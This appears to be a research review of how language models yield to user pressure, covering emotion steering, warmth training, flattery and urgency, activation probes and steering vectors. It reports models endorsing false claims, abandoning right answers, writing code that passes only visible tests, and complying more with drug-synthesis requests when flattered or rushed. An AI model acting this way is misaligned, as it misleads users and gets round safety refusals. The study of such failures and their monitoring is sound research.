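Researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that directions for happy, loving and calm were linked to sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. A later study on the forum LessWrong looked for the cause of this link in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B. Training on human feedback might teach models to seek approval. If approval-seeking is mixed in with positive emotion, it could be the part that produces sycophancy.

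The study computed emotion directions from generated stories, 600 per emotion, after removing variation that also appeared in neutral stories. It averaged the directions for happy, loving and proud into a positive direction, p, and those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a compliance direction, c. The models then replied to 100 prompts containing delusions, pseudoscience, bad business ideas and other dubious claims. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed the claim and whether its tone was warm or harsh.

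Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering along p raised the rate in both models, and so did steering along c, which brought it to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But the two directions overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7. The study therefore removed from each the part that it shares with the other. For p and c of unit length and with cosine similarity ρ, this leaves

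compliance remainder = c − ρp

positive remainder = p − ρc

The positive remainder still raised sycophancy, but the study reports that the compliance remainder lowered it while the tone stayed warm. The pattern was similar in Qwen when the user replied with frustration and accused the model of being closed-minded, without offering new evidence.

This is good evidence that approval-seeking, as these stories capture it, is not why positive emotion increases sycophancy. The evidence that approval-seeking reduces sycophancy is weaker, since the rate in Qwen fell only from about 20% to about 18%. The opposite effects of the two remainders are also partly a product of the method. Whatever p and c represent, their remainders have a cosine similarity of −ρ, here about −0.7, so if moving along one raises sycophancy, moving along the other should lower it somewhat.

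The compliance remainder is also no longer approval-seeking in the ordinary sense, since it lacks whatever approval-seeking shares with happiness. Still, a direction that keeps replies warm without increasing agreement would help a developer reduce sycophancy without making the model cold.

These results may overlap with those on arousal. Llama rated joy, love and pride as both pleasant and fairly high in arousal, so a direction built from similar emotions might move a model along both the valence and arousal axes. The link between "calm" and sycophancy in Claude is harder to explain by arousal, and suggests that valence matters separately. The studies also measured different things, since endorsing a delusion involves a factual error and agreeing with a user's politics does not.

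### Training a model to be warm

Developers often train assistants to sound friendly, which could permanently strengthen the same tendency. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), using GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the same content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

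Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors after warmth training, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The stakes are high or low | 7.4 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

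In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Anger or happiness from the user did not significantly change the effect of the training. The figures compare warm models with the originals, so the smaller gap for admiration does not show that flattery made the warm models more accurate. The original models may also have made more errors.

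Three of the models were about as accurate as before, or more accurate, after training on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations, so the training process alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. The shorter length of warm replies accounted for less than half a point of the loss. But the warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, and that models learn the warmth and the softening together.

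The warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, so warmth can increase agreement with false beliefs without weakening refusal. Raising arousal, by contrast, affected both. Ibrahim and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so it is unknown whether warmth training moves a model along the positive direction from the LessWrong study.

### Flattery and pleas aimed at the model

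Flattery seems to raise the scores a model gives, but not by much. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, with or without a persuasive sentence. The flattering sentences appealed to the judge's expertise. The table summarises results for four judges on six sets of problems, and the average increase includes only cases where the score rose.

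| Technique | Cases where the score rose, of 24 | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the judge's earlier verdicts | 22 | 3.55% |
| Stress on effort that deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Claim that an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% |

If flattery did nothing, scores would still rise in about 12 of the 24 cases by chance. For a solution that would otherwise score 3.6, an increase of 1.21% is about 0.04 points. Appeals to pity lowered the scores that Qwen2.5-72B gave on all six sets. The sample plea includes an admission that the solution "may have certain limitations", which is a reason to mark it down. Across the 14 judges Hwang and colleagues tested, larger models were not much more resistant to persuasion.

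Praise had a clearer effect on refusals. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help in making regulated drugs. Average compliance was 26% when the message praised how clearly the model explains things, and 19% when a similar message left out the praise. Across seven persuasion techniques, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose even though the models reasoned before answering, and one model's reasoning included the remark that the user was "trying to butter me up".

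Reasoning may protect models better in other tasks. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced the influence of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play on triage decisions by 65% on average. On BBQ questions, the reduction was only 5 to 26%.

Different emotions can shift a model's feedback in opposite directions. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added emotional sentences to requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini's feedback usually became more positive when the added sentence was joyful and less positive when it expressed insecurity. Encouragement written by the model made feedback more positive on all three kinds of work, but encouragement written by people did so only for arguments. GPT-4o mini also wrote most of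 the added sentences and judged the feedback, and Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests.

The closest evidence on how flattery affects a model's internal representations comes from Jain and colleagues, who sorted their situations by kind of pressure. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophantic replies, scoring up to 0.99 out of 1 when the system prompt described an ingratiating person. This pressure also moved Gemma-2-9B's activations furthest along the directions for the ingratiating mode.

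But the system prompt had already instructed the model to act like someone who seeks approval, and all three modes already scored high, at 0.79 or above. The result shows that flattery strengthens a role the model is playing, but it doesn't establish that flattery activates the same directions in an ordinary assistant. To isolate the effect of flattery, a researcher could give a model the same wrong claim with and without a compliment, then test whether removing the resulting difference in activations restores the right answer.

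### Urgency

In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, time pressure raised compliance from 54% to 63%. This multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5, nearly the same as for praise. Their example is a machine-formatted request stating that the system would restart in about 80 seconds. The wording of each technique strongly affected the results, so the researchers caution against treating the results as a general ranking.

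Sellers create urgency by claiming that a product is about to run out, but this barely affects AI shopping agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more an agent would pay for a product with a given sales message. Agents would pay about 20% more when the message claimed expert authority, but almost nothing more when it claimed scarcity. This may be because an agent comparing products has little reason to hurry. Urgency could still matter where a delay would harm someone.

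*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) extracts a direction for urgency from the activations of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Usman gave the model four programming tasks that are impossible under the stated rules, then sent follow-ups in different emotional tones. The urgent version said that a system was down and "every minute costs real users". The direction is the average activation after an urgent follow-up minus the average after a calm one.

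Urgency produced the largest internal shift of the seven tones tested, but only 3 of 20 urgent replies contained signs of a shortcut, such as writing code that passes only the visible tests. A follow-up that explicitly permitted a shortcut produced the smallest shift, yet 11 of 20 replies contained such signs. The size of the internal shift therefore poorly predicted how often signs of shortcuts appeared. The urgency direction was also almost identical to the direction for a follow-up saying that senior leaders were watching (cosine similarity 0.957), so it may represent high stakes in general.

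This direction cannot yet explain yielding. Usman took the activations at the end of the finished replies, so they may reflect what the model wrote more than why it wrote it. The urgent message also included a request for something that works on the visible inputs, so it combined an instruction with pressure. Usman steered only with the direction for permitted shortcuts, on four prompts. This had the expected effect in a 2-billion-parameter model but the opposite effect in the smaller model.

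Arousal is the closest proxy for urgency that researchers have so far shown to affect both refusal and agreement. An urgent message describes an agitated situation, so it might raise arousal inside a model and make it more compliant. This link is an inference, because the experiments added the arousal axis directly to the model's activations and did not measure whether urgent requests shift activations along it.

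## Whether yielding can be predicted from activations before the reply

If activations computed before the reply showed that a model was about to yield, a developer could have the model reconsider before it answered. Published results seem to disagree about whether activations can show this. Probes trained by Genadi and colleagues recognised sycophancy with up to 99.6% accuracy, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil found directions that barely beat chance. The studies differ in when the activations were read, what the classifier had to distinguish and how strictly it was tested.

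### Two small models under pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer without evidence in four separate conversations. Another language model judged which answer was final in each reply. Searching the replies for the correct answer instead would have lowered the measured flip rates by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a model can mention the correct answer while giving it up, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus."

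| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, all challenges | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Flip rate, bare doubt | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Flip rate, user claims expertise | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Flip rate, user is upset | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| Flip rate, everyone else disagrees | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Right answer withdrawn, none given instead | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Recovery rate, all challenges | 12.5% | 14.0% |

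Both models changed right answers to wrong ones at about three times the rate that they changed wrong answers to right ones. Part of the gap comes from how the changes are measured, since any wrong answer counts as a flip but only the right one counts as a recovery.

Bare doubt worked best on Qwen, and the upset user worked best on Llama. Llama changed its answer to 32 questions only for the upset user and to 8 only for bare doubt, but each challenge had a single wording. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports a follow-up with five wordings of each, which found no such difference in the same Llama model (30 questions against 35). The difference did appear in Llama-3.1-8B (45 against 19), and bare doubt remained stronger in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The most effective challenge therefore varies between models, although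 the original Llama result was mostly due to one particular wording.

The follow-up covered eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, flip and recovery rates were nearly equal: 18.3% and 19.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 31.9% and 33.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the recovery rate was the higher of the two (22.9% against 15.1%). Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters to double-check is roughly neutral. That would be true of a model that is right half the time. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule:

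change in accuracy = (1 − a) c − a k

where a is the initial accuracy, c the recovery rate and k the flip rate. Qwen2.5-7B first answered at least 345 of the 568 questions correctly, or 61%. At its measured rates, a challenge to every answer would change its accuracy by 0.39 × 0.194 − 0.61 × 0.183 ≈ −0.036, a loss of 3.6 percentage points.

### How a direction can come from noise

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for an early sign of yielding in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the second reply. They computed the difference between the mean activations of conversations in which the model flipped and those in which it held firm. In a pilot with Qwen, using 26 conversations of each kind from 13 questions, this direction separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC was 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, which is suspicious because a real signal would probably be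 stronger at some layers than at others.

The direction had overfitted, meaning that it reflected accidents of the examples that produced it. Suppose the activations were pure noise, 1,536 independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The direction v is the average of the 26 yielding examples minus the average of the 26 firm ones. Each yielding example x is part of the first average, so its dot product with v includes the term

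(x · x) / 26 ≈ 1536 / 26 ≈ 59

The other terms average zero and are typically about 11 in size. Yielding examples would therefore score around 59 and firm ones around −59, so the direction would separate them perfectly despite containing no information about yielding. A new example is in neither average, so it would score around zero whether or not the model yielded. The numbers in real activations are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

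Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for this by scoring the conversations about each question with a direction computed only from conversations about the other questions. Leaving out only the conversation being scored would not have been enough, because the four conversations about a question share most of their text. The pilot's score fell from 0.81 to 0.53. With the full sample, the best layer scored 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama.

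To find the score expected by chance, they randomly reassigned the labels "flipped" and "held firm" among each question's conversations and ran everything again, 20 times in all. In Qwen, the shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The threshold was two standard deviations above the average:

0.504 + 2 × 0.035 = 0.574

Qwen's real score of 0.582 barely exceeded this threshold. It was also the highest score from 28 layers, so a margin this narrow could easily be luck. Llama's 0.548 was below its threshold of 0.581. Neither score came close to 0.70, which Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance as the minimum for a useful direction.

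A low score could also mean that the procedure doesn't work. A positive control used the same procedure to distinguish prompts that contained a challenge from prompts that did not, and it scored 1.00 in both models. This rules out a broken procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure would detect a subtle signal. The two kinds of prompt differ in length and wording, which makes them easy to distinguish, and the direction worked best in the first layers.

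### A signal in larger models

The follow-up repeated the test on all eight models:

| Model | AUROC on held-out questions | Threshold from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 |

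Only the three models with 7 billion or more parameters reached 0.70. The 14-billion-parameter model's lower score may be due to a shortage of examples, since it flipped in only 123 conversations.

These scores probably overstate how well the direction predicts yielding. Each question had one conversation for each type of challenge, so a flip and a firm answer on the same question always followed different types of challenge. Bare doubt caused many more flips in Qwen2.5-7B than an upset user did, so a direction that only detected bare doubt would score above chance. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the type of challenge and the outcome.

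Some of the signal seems to come from the type of challenge. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer passed their own thresholds, although a first layer can hardly have computed whether the model will yield. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by computing a separate direction within each type of challenge. In the three larger models, the cosine similarities between these directions were all positive, from 0.10 to 0.74. The signal therefore does not come only from the type of challenge, though the check was not planned in advance and does not control for how hard the questions were.

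They also searched individual attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues had found the most steerable signal. The best of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads scored 0.840, but with shuffled labels the best head still exceeded 0.821 in one run out of 20. Searching hundreds of heads will nearly always turn up a high score, so researchers have to compare the best score from real labels with the best score from shuffled ones.

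A direction that predicts yielding may not cause it. Removing the direction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate on held-out questions from 17.8% to 13.0%, but had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. Running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one outcome in ten, which suggests that many of these answers were close calls. The judge's labels also differed from a human reader's on 19% of 200 replies, and mislabelled outcomes limit how well any probe can score.

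### Confidence and the length of the reply

Lee looked for signs of yielding even earlier, before Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B gave their first answers to multiple-choice questions. The probability a model assigned to its first answer predicted whether it would abandon a right answer, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. Adding a probe on the activations raised the AUROC to 0.80–0.84 in three of four runs. The fourth run, which contained only 58 flips, showed no gain. The probe alone never predicted significantly better than that probability.

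Aamir and Bin Adil's matching removes this information, because all four conversations about a question start with the same answer, given with the same confidence. Their scores therefore show which challenge will overturn a given answer, while Lee's show which answers are fragile. The matching explains only part of the gap, because a version without it still scored only 0.56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.58 in Llama-3.2-1B.

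The text a model writes after the challenge also affects whether it yields. Lee let models write up to 96 or up to 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. With the higher limit, Qwen3-4B's flip rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6% and its recovery rate from 12.3% to 43.2%. The activations before the reply do not depend on the limit, so they cannot fully determine whether the model yields. Aamir and Bin Adil capped replies at 150 tokens and asked for concise answers, so their recovery rates might have been higher with a higher limit.

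Lee also trained a probe only on initially wrong answers, to predict which ones the model would correct, and tested it on initially right answers. When replies were short, the probe predicted to some extent which right answers Qwen3-4B would abandon (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the layer), but it did not when replies were long (0.41 to 0.49). When a model can reason only briefly, the early signal thus partly reflects a general readiness to change answers. A monitor built on that signal would flag useful corrections as well as yielding.

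### Classifiers that read the finished reply

The highest scores come from detecting yielding in a reply rather than predicting it beforehand. Baez and colleagues read activations at the end of the finished reply. The examples that Genadi and colleagues labelled include the model's second answer, so their probes probably had access to it. A classifier with access to the reply can succeed by recognising an apology or a changed answer.

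Studies differ in what their probes detect, as well as in when they read the activations. Pandey's probe read the last token of the prompt, but it learned to detect that the user was wrong rather than that the model would yield.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, developed a detector that also reads finished replies. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more and more sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. This gave seven levels, from −3 to +3. They ran the replies through Llama-3.1-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 65,536 features. They kept those whose average strength never fell from one level to the next:

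mean at level 0 ≤ mean at +1 ≤ mean at +2 ≤ mean at +3

They kept a second set that met the same condition from 0 to −3. The aim was to discard features that differ between sycophantic and neutral replies by chance.

A simple classifier using the selected features labeled replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and was at least as accurate on three new sets of topics. A classifier without the selection step also reached 98.3% on the original topics, but only 90.0 to 96.7% on the new ones. Selecting features seems to help most on new topics.

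Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same replies correctly only 60.0 to 63.9% of the time. Much of the gap between it and the classifier may come from a disagreement about which replies count as "neutral". On a scale from −10 to +10, another Gemini model gave the "neutral" replies an average sycophancy score of 6.0. If the three classes were equally common, a judge that called every neutral reply sycophantic and made no other mistakes would score about 67%. The classifier's task was also easy, since it compared neutral replies with the two extremes. Ordinary replies under pressure are likely to be less clear-cut.

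### Yielding during a chain of thought

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so their activations can be measured after the reply begins but before the answer. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user talked about personal worries or uncertainty, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

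To find where a model committed itself, they cut its chain of thought off before a given sentence and generated 20 new endings, then did the same with the sentence included. A sentence's importance is

importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with it

If 16 of 20 endings are right without the sentence and 4 of 20 are right with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 counts as a sycophantic anchor. In one case, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model at first favoured the right answer by about 220 to 1, but after a sentence that referred to the tsunami, it favoured the user's answer by about 11 to 1.

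Linear probes at the ends of sentences distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer, with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85% (the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing scores 50%). A monitor would have to distinguish anchors from all other sentences, and on that task the probes scored 73 to 78%.

Duszenko and colleagues conclude that yielding builds up as the model reasons. Probes at the last token of the prompt scored 55 to 68%. Scores rose over the last 30 tokens of an anchor, reaching 73 to 78% at its final token. But 68% in the smallest model is well above chance, so the prompt seems to have some influence. The low scores could also be partly an artefact of the comparison. If it included anchors and ordinary sentences from the same conversation, both had the same prompt, so no probe could tell them apart at the prompt's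 last token.

Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion had already affected the activations at the last prompt token before the model selected an answer. Their models mostly answered immediately, so they also computed the answer at that token. A reasoning model has many more steps before it answers, and these can strengthen or reverse the opinion's influence.

Both the labels and the test leave some doubt about the probe scores. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or at least ten for each conversation that could have contained any. Chains of thought averaged about 20 sentences, so accuracy would have had to collapse and recover repeatedly within each one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a few decisive sentences. The researchers also describe splitting the data into training and test sets at random, not by conversation.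 If sentences from one conversation were in both sets, the scores would be inflated, a problem that Aamir and Bin Adil avoid by holding out questions.

The activations did not always reveal more than the text. The preprint, *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), compares the probes with a classifier that sees only word frequencies, using a looser definition of an anchor (importance of at least 0.2):

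| Model | Probe on activations | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Activations had a large advantage only in the Llama model. Falcon combines attention with another mechanism that carries information between tokens, and Duszenko suggests that the signal may be stored there, where the probe can't detect it. Falcon's yielding may also be easier to see in its words.

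### Persuasion over several turns

In an earlier study, *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations as it read transcripts in which one speaker tried to persuade another. The probes tracked whether the other speaker had been persuaded throughout each conversation, so they do not measure whether Llama itself would yield.

The probes were trained on about 100 generated conversations of each kind. On another set of generated conversations, they were perfectly accurate at the second-to-last turn, when the listener usually decided. On transcripts of people asking others to donate to charity, their score peaked around the middle, where most people said whether they would give. In both cases, the probes did best once the listener had stated the decision, and the opening turns showed little sign of it.

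Later turns could distort the probe's estimate. After one person had clearly refused, the estimated probability of persuasion rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" A monitor run only at the end of a long conversation could err in the same way, which is a reason to run it after every turn. Running the probe on stored activations takes far less compute than repeatedly prompting a language model to judge the transcript.

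### What a monitor could do now

Before a model replies, a monitor could use the model's confidence in its first answer, supplemented by a probe, to identify answers the model is likely to abandon if challenged. The monitor could then let the model reason longer or have it check a source. But confidence misses some cases. With long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

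During a chain of thought, a probe could check each sentence and have the model rewrite any that it flags. Duszenko and colleagues found that anchors tended to occur 5 to 15% of the way through, which would leave time to intervene. But false alarms would be common. Suppose a chain of thought has 20 sentences, one of which is an anchor, and the probe classifies 77.5% of both anchors and other sentences correctly. It would wrongly flag an average of 19 × 0.225 ≈ 4.3 sentences, and only about 15% of the sentences it flagged would be anchors.

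Activation classifiers are accurate when applied after the reply, but a system can often detect a changed answer without them by comparing the model's replies before and after the pressure. The classifiers may be more useful for flattery and other behaviour where there are no answers to compare.

A monitor also needs to distinguish yielding from a justified change of answer. The pre-reply tests used only challenges without evidence, so a probe that scored well on them might give an equally strong signal when a model is about to accept a sound correction. Researchers could test this by giving the same model bare objections and reference notes, then checking whether the probe flags only changes the evidence doesn't justify.

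The models tested so far are also much smaller than the largest ones. Aamir and Bin Adil tested activations before the reply in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Lee tested models of up to 8 billion, as did Duszenko and colleagues. The rise in scores at about 7 billion might continue in larger models, but the lower score at 14 billion doesn't suggest that it will. Models that yield less often also provide fewer examples of yielding to learn from, so testing them will require many more questions or stronger pressure.

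## Whether steering reduces yielding without reducing warranted agreement

An intervention against yielding has to distinguish yielding from justified agreement, just as a monitor does. Most steering experiments don't test for this. They measure only how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, so a model that disagreed with every user would get a perfect score.

### What a low sycophancy score can hide

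Much of this work uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced on Llama 2 in a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, use a typical version. Each prompt contains a short biography in which a user states an opinion, followed by a question with two options. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter that agrees with the user and another copy ends with the other letter. The researchers average the difference in activations at that letter over 450 prompts:

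v = mean of (h with the agreeing letter − h with the other letter)

The two copies are otherwise identical, so the subtraction cancels the topic and the wording. The agreeing letter is A in exactly half of the prompts, which keeps the vector from encoding a preference for one letter. Subtracting the vector while the model runs should make it agree less. But the pairs don't distinguish between warranted and unwarranted agreement, so the vector may represent agreement in general.

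Yang and colleagues tested such vectors on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another model scored the responses to 20 open-ended prompts for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering lowered the average score from 27.2 to 16.2 in OLMo 3 7B, from 23.0 to 16.8 in SmolLM3-3B and from 21.5 to 16.2 in Tülu 3 8B. Only the fall in OLMo clearly exceeds the sampling error. All the prompts contained misguided beliefs, so the test did not measure whether the steered models also became less willing to agree with sound ones.

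Larger reductions can be just as hard to interpret. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five models multiple-choice questions in which fictitious experts endorsed a wrong option. They built a steering vector from the difference that the five most influential tokens made to the activations. Steering cut agreement with the experts from 96% to 25% in the strongest case. But the questions had four options, so a model that chose at random would also agree with the experts 25% of the time. The figure alone does not show whether the model recovered its knowledge or lost the ability to answer. Every prompt contained a wrong claim, so the experiment did not test whether steering also reduces agreement with experts who are right.

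### What a fair test measures

A fair test of steering measures how often the model corrects wrong answers after a challenge, as well as how often it abandons right ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when challenged, abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. It ends with 48 + 16 = 64 right answers. Steering that stopped every change would keep the model from abandoning any right answers but leave it with only 60.

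The test also has to include true statements from users and compare insistence with evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. It added the right answer as the user's opinion, followed by "I am not sure", and counted how often the models accepted it. This exposes a model that rejects whatever a user suggests. But a hesitant guess is weak evidence, and a model that accepts it may be yielding to a user who happens to be right. Ma and colleagues used reference notes, which give a model a better reason to change its answer.

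*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) puts pressure and evidence in the same prompt. The user asserts one answer, a supplied text supports another, and the model's earlier answer differs from both. The model's choice shows whether it followed the user, switched to the text's answer or kept its earlier one. But the texts are deliberately counterfactual, so the test rewards a model for following a document over correct knowledge.

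Steering for one trait can also shift refusal, so a full test would include harmful requests.

### Both sides of the same opinion

Buchan used what the paper calls a dual-stance evaluation to measure how steering affects agreement with true statements. For each of 25 topics, a user stated an opinion to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in some conversations and the opposite opinion in others. The topics ranged from matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, to settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to answer YES or NO before explaining, and sampled 20 replies to each statement.

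Testing only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to have a fairly stable preference for books. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, mostly matters of taste, and agreement on them averaged 93%.

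Adding the difference-in-means vector for disagreement at layer 8, at a strength of 2.0, cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting rate of 96%. The 14% figure apparently excludes the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time before steering. Across all six settled facts, agreement fell by 20%.

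A test that used only false factual claims would have missed this drawback, because the model agreed with such claims less than 6% of the time before steering, and steering barely changed that rate.

Buchan concludes that the vector suppresses agreement in general but affects some kinds more than others. Buchan rules out a uniform push towards disagreement because the two groups started at similar agreement rates. But agreement rates near 100% conceal large differences in how strongly a model favours an answer. If steering lowered the log-odds of YES by 5 for every statement, a YES with a probability of 95% would fall to 11%, while one with a probability of 99.99% would fall only to 98.5%. Twenty replies are too few to reliably distinguish these two starting points, so a uniform push could still explain much of the pattern. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO directly would settle this.

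The size of steering's effect on a topic correlated with the lower of the topic's two agreement rates, at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because steering has less agreement to remove when the model already rejects one side of a topic.

Buchan also repeated the test with different prompts, at half the steering strength, on three sycophantic topics and three facts:

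| Prompt | Sycophantic agreement, before and after | Agreement with true statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93%, 41% | 100%, 97% |
| Neutral | 5%, 0% | 100%, 70% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 2%, 2% | 100%, 93% |

Under the neutral prompt, the model showed almost no sycophancy for steering to remove, yet the steered model rejected 30% of the true statements. That figure is based on only 30 replies about three facts, so one fact could account for most of the rejections. Even so, the comparison supports changing the prompt rather than steering, because dropping the request to act as a friend removed nearly all of the sycophancy without reducing agreement with these facts.

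### Reading a distinction and changing it

Buchan then asked whether the model's activations distinguish sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. For each kind, Buchan found the ten directions along which the activations varied most, which together span a subspace. The similarity of two such subspaces depends on the angles between their matched directions:

similarity = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₁₀) / 10

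Subspace similarity is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. The similarity between the sycophantic and factual subspaces was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. But the steering vector lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one.

In a simplified case, an activation has two numbers, the first for sycophantic agreement and the second for factual agreement. A researcher can tell the two kinds apart by reading the numbers, but adding a steering vector such as (−0.7, −0.7) lowers both.

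This failure is partly due to the choice of vector. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, so the vector contains whatever sycophantic and warranted agreement share. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a narrower contrast, and their vector for sycophantic agreement was more selective but had little effect in their harder test.

Even if a vector isolates a distinction that researchers can read from activations, steering with it has no effect unless later layers use that distinction. Genadi and colleagues ran into the same limit with their residual-stream probes.

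The two subspaces could also differ because of subject matter, even if the model represented both kinds of agreement in the same way. Activations vary with subject, and the sycophantic examples were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones were about vaccines, evolution and the Moon. The random divisions mixed the subjects, so they do not control for this difference. Comparing one set of sycophantic topics with another would control for it.

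Buchan suggests two reasons why steering affected the two kinds of agreement so differently. The distinction may exist in a few attention heads and become diluted in the residual stream, or it may emerge only as the model writes its reply. Steering individual heads should be selective only in the first case. Buchan could not repeat the test on a second model because steering lowered Mistral-7B's sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

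### Personas that doubt or scrutinise

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. It built each vector by comparing the model's activations when playing the role with those for its default persona, without using examples of sycophancy. It then tuned the strength of each vector on separate questions and compared the role vectors with a CAA vector built to target sycophancy.

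The test used two-option philosophical questions on which the user had stated a view. In the table below, the logit gap is the logit of the user's answer minus the logit of the other answer, and agreement is how often the model preferred the user's answer. The first row gives the levels without steering, and the other rows give changes from those levels.

| Vector | Gemma, logit gap | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, logit gap | Qwen, agreement |
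|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
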